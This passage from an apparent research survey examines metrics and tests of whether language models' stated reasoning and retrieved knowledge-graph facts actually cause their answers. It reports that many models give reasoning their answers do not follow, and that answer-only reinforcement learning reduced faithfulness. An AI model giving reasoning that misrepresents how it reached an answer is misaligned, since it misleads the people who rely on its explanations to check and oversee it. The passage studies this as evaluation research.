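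Other papers use "faithful" in related senses, which adds to the confusion. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) checked language models' written reasoning against graphs and found a large gap between the accuracy of the answers and the "faithfulness" of the reasoning. They conclude that models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. In *CARA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an answer faithful if the retrieved text supports its factual claims.

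A path can exist in the graph without being the reason for the model's answer. For example, GPT-5.5 may answer from memory that Ana works in France and only then cite the path through Orbis.

A path can also fail the check on edges and still show what the model used. When the graph lacks an edge that XoG needs, an embedding model proposes likely entities and the language model chooses among them. The resulting path then contains an edge that isn't in the graph. These guessed edges affect many answers. With GPT-3.5 on WebQSP and the cut graph, XoG's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 62.0% when its developers turned off the embedding model's proposals. If an answer depended on a guessed edge, leaving that edge out of the displayed path would make the path less faithful to the model.

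### Knowledge Grounded Rate and Faithful-F1

Liu, Zhou and Wang try to measure how often answers come from the graph instead of memory. They label each answer by how the system produced it and give each label a weight:

- 1 if a query to the graph produced the answer directly
- 0.5 if the graph supplied partial results, such as a list of candidates, and the language model settled the answer with the help of its memory
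- 0 if the language model answered from memory alone

The Knowledge Grounded Rate (KGR) is the average weight over all questions. If a system answers 60 questions out of 100 by query, 20 with partial results and 20 from memory, its KGR is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The second measure multiplies this by F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers returned:

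Faithful-F1 = KGR × F1

If the same system has an F1 of 0.6, its Faithful-F1 is 0.42.

Their own system, CCoR, does well on these measures because it does as much as possible with queries. The language model chooses a chain of relations that leads to candidate answers, then a second chain that tests them against any further condition in the question. For example, one question was which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. CCoR's first chain finds eight teams, and its second keeps only the one with that song, Washington Huskies football. CCoR called the language model six times. ToG and a related system, Plan-on-Graph (PoG), each called it at least 30 times, resorted to its memory and answered "University of Washington".

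With GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, the scores out of 100 were:

| Method | F1, WebQSP | KGR, WebQSP | Faithful-F1, WebQSP | F1, CWQ | KGR, CWQ | Faithful-F1, CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 46.4 | 0 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ToG | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| PoG | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

The low KGR of ToG and PoG on CWQ means that these systems often relied on memory for at least part of the answer, even though they had searched a graph.

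Faithful-F1 is harder to interpret because it multiplies two averages, so two systems can get the same score even if one's correct answers all come from the graph and the other's all come from memory. Suppose a system answers five questions by querying the graph and five from memory, and only the five from memory are right. Its F1 and KGR are both 0.5, so its Faithful-F1 is 0.25. It would also get 0.25 if only the five answers from the graph were right.

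The labels also describe only how a run ended, so they don't show what the answer depended on. When CCoR's query produces the answer, the language model can't replace it with one learned in training, so the chain of relations is a faithful record of how the answer was produced, much like a walking agent's path. In ToG, the language model writes the answer, and a log can show that the model received the right facts but not that it used them. Liu and colleagues didn't change any facts to see whether the answers changed too. KGR also doesn't measure why a model chose its relations, and a model that learned Robinson's team in training could choose relations because they lead to that team.

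### Changing the retrieved facts

To find out whether an answer depends on the retrieved facts, a researcher can change them and ask the question again. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) alters nodes, edges or parts of a retrieved path and observes how the model's output changes. *XGRAG* (2026) does this for each node and edge of a retrieved graph and measures how much the answer's meaning changes. It then rescales these differences within each question to compare the parts of the graph, which can make an edge look important even when the answer hardly changed. For example, if removing each of three edges in turn changes the answer by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and the largest change is rescaled to 1, the third edge gets the top score although the model may have ignored all three.

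*CARA* avoids the rerun by prompting a language model to judge whether a piece of evidence is essential to the answer. This may be a good way to choose evidence, but it doesn't test what happens when the evidence is removed.

Replacing a fact usually reveals more than removing it. If a researcher removes the fact that Orbis is based in France, the model can still answer France from memory. If she instead changes France to Belgium in every retrieved fact, a model that relies on those facts should answer Belgium.

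Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, ran a test of this kind on 12 language models. They gave each model a question, triples from Freebase and short texts based on Wikipedia. In one condition, they replaced the correct answer in the triples with a plausible wrong one and left the texts correct. In another, the triples were correct and the texts were wrong. The prompt warned that the sources might conflict. For 802 questions that either source could answer alone, the percentage of responses that matched the full set of correct answers was:

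| Model | Both correct | False triples | False texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3 | 32.1 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 32.7 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini | 86.9 | 38.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 7.6 | 52.4 |

The false triples changed many answers, even though the texts contradicted them and the models probably knew some of the answers already. This is good evidence that retrieved facts can cause a language model's answer.

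A response that lists both the right and the wrong answer also fails to match, so the drop doesn't show that the models relied on the false triples every time. Such a response has an F1 of about 67 out of 100, since half its answers are correct and none is missing. With false triples, GPT-5.1's average F1 was 46.7. If all its partly correct responses listed both answers, they made up about 22% of responses, and about 46% were entirely wrong.

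A triple's influence also depended on the prompt. When Zhao and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, 11 of the 12 handled false triples better, but some of the weaker models made more mistakes with false texts. In one example, a triple correctly gives New York City as the place where Richard Nixon died, while a false text gives Los Angeles. GPT-4o answered with both cities when asked directly, but when asked to reason first, it chose Los Angeles, and its stated reason was that the text was more detailed. The order of the evidence also mattered, changing Qwen3-8B's F1 score by almost 20 points when the triples were false.

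*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) changed single edges in a small artificial graph and asked two-step questions. The models often ignored the changed fact and answered from what they had learned in training, though some relied on the changed fact too much. These questions required models to combine a new fact with remembered ones, while Zhao and colleagues' models could read the answer straight from a triple.

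Zhao and colleagues also gave the models the facts. An agent like GraphWalker instead chooses which facts to fetch, and it might keep searching when one contradicts its memory. To test such an agent, a researcher would have to change the graph before the agent explores it, then count how often the agent's answer reflects the change.

### Changing the stated reasoning

A researcher can also edit what the model has written about the facts without changing the facts themselves. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) does this with intermediate results such as checklists and queries. Each edit implies a new correct decision, so the researcher can check whether the model makes that decision.

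*LIFT* (2025) uses a finer measure, the drop in the answer's log-probability when a reasoning step changes:

faithfulness of step i = log p(answer | original reasoning) − log p(answer | reasoning with step i replaced)

If replacing the step about Orbis lowers the probability of France from 0.9 to 0.3, the step scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the step scores 0. The measure can therefore detect a drop in the answer's probability even when the model's top choice stays the same.

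The largest of these tests is the benchmark that Han, Lee and Do (2026) introduced in *RFEval*. It has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, law and code, but none that use a knowledge graph. The researchers first let a model solve a problem normally. They then start its reasoning for it, with a flawed argument for a different conclusion, and let it continue. The model counts as faithful on that problem if it meets two conditions:

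- **Stance consistency:** in both runs, the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model explains why it changed its mind.
- **Causal influence:** the flawed argument changes the conclusion of the model's new reasoning or its answer.

Suppose a model normally concludes, correctly, that Ana works in France. A researcher begins the model's reasoning with "Orbis has an office in Spain, so Ana works in Spain." If the model continues from there and answers Spain, the answer is wrong but the reasoning is faithful. If its reasoning still concludes that she works in Spain but it then answers France without explanation, the answer is right but the reasoning is unfaithful, because the answer evidently came from somewhere else.

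A model could also object that an office in Spain doesn't show where Ana works, and return to its original answer, France. This is the most sensible response, but the definition of causal influence counts it as unfaithful because the new reasoning and the answer both still conclude France. The overall rate of unfaithfulness therefore includes some cases where the model openly corrects the error. These probably don't make up most of it, since Han and colleagues found that most failures came from inconsistency.

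Across 12 openly available models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The share of faithful results ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and larger models weren't reliably more faithful. After controlling for model and task, Han and colleagues found no significant link between accuracy and faithfulness.

The share of faithful results fell when reinforcement learning was added after training on examples, from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that the cause is the reward, which depends mainly on the format and the final answer, not on whether the reasoning leads to that answer. GraphWalker is also trained first on examples and then with a reward for the answer alone. Xu and colleagues report that the second stage made the agent more accurate and more thorough in its searches, but they didn't test whether its answers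 depend on its reasoning.
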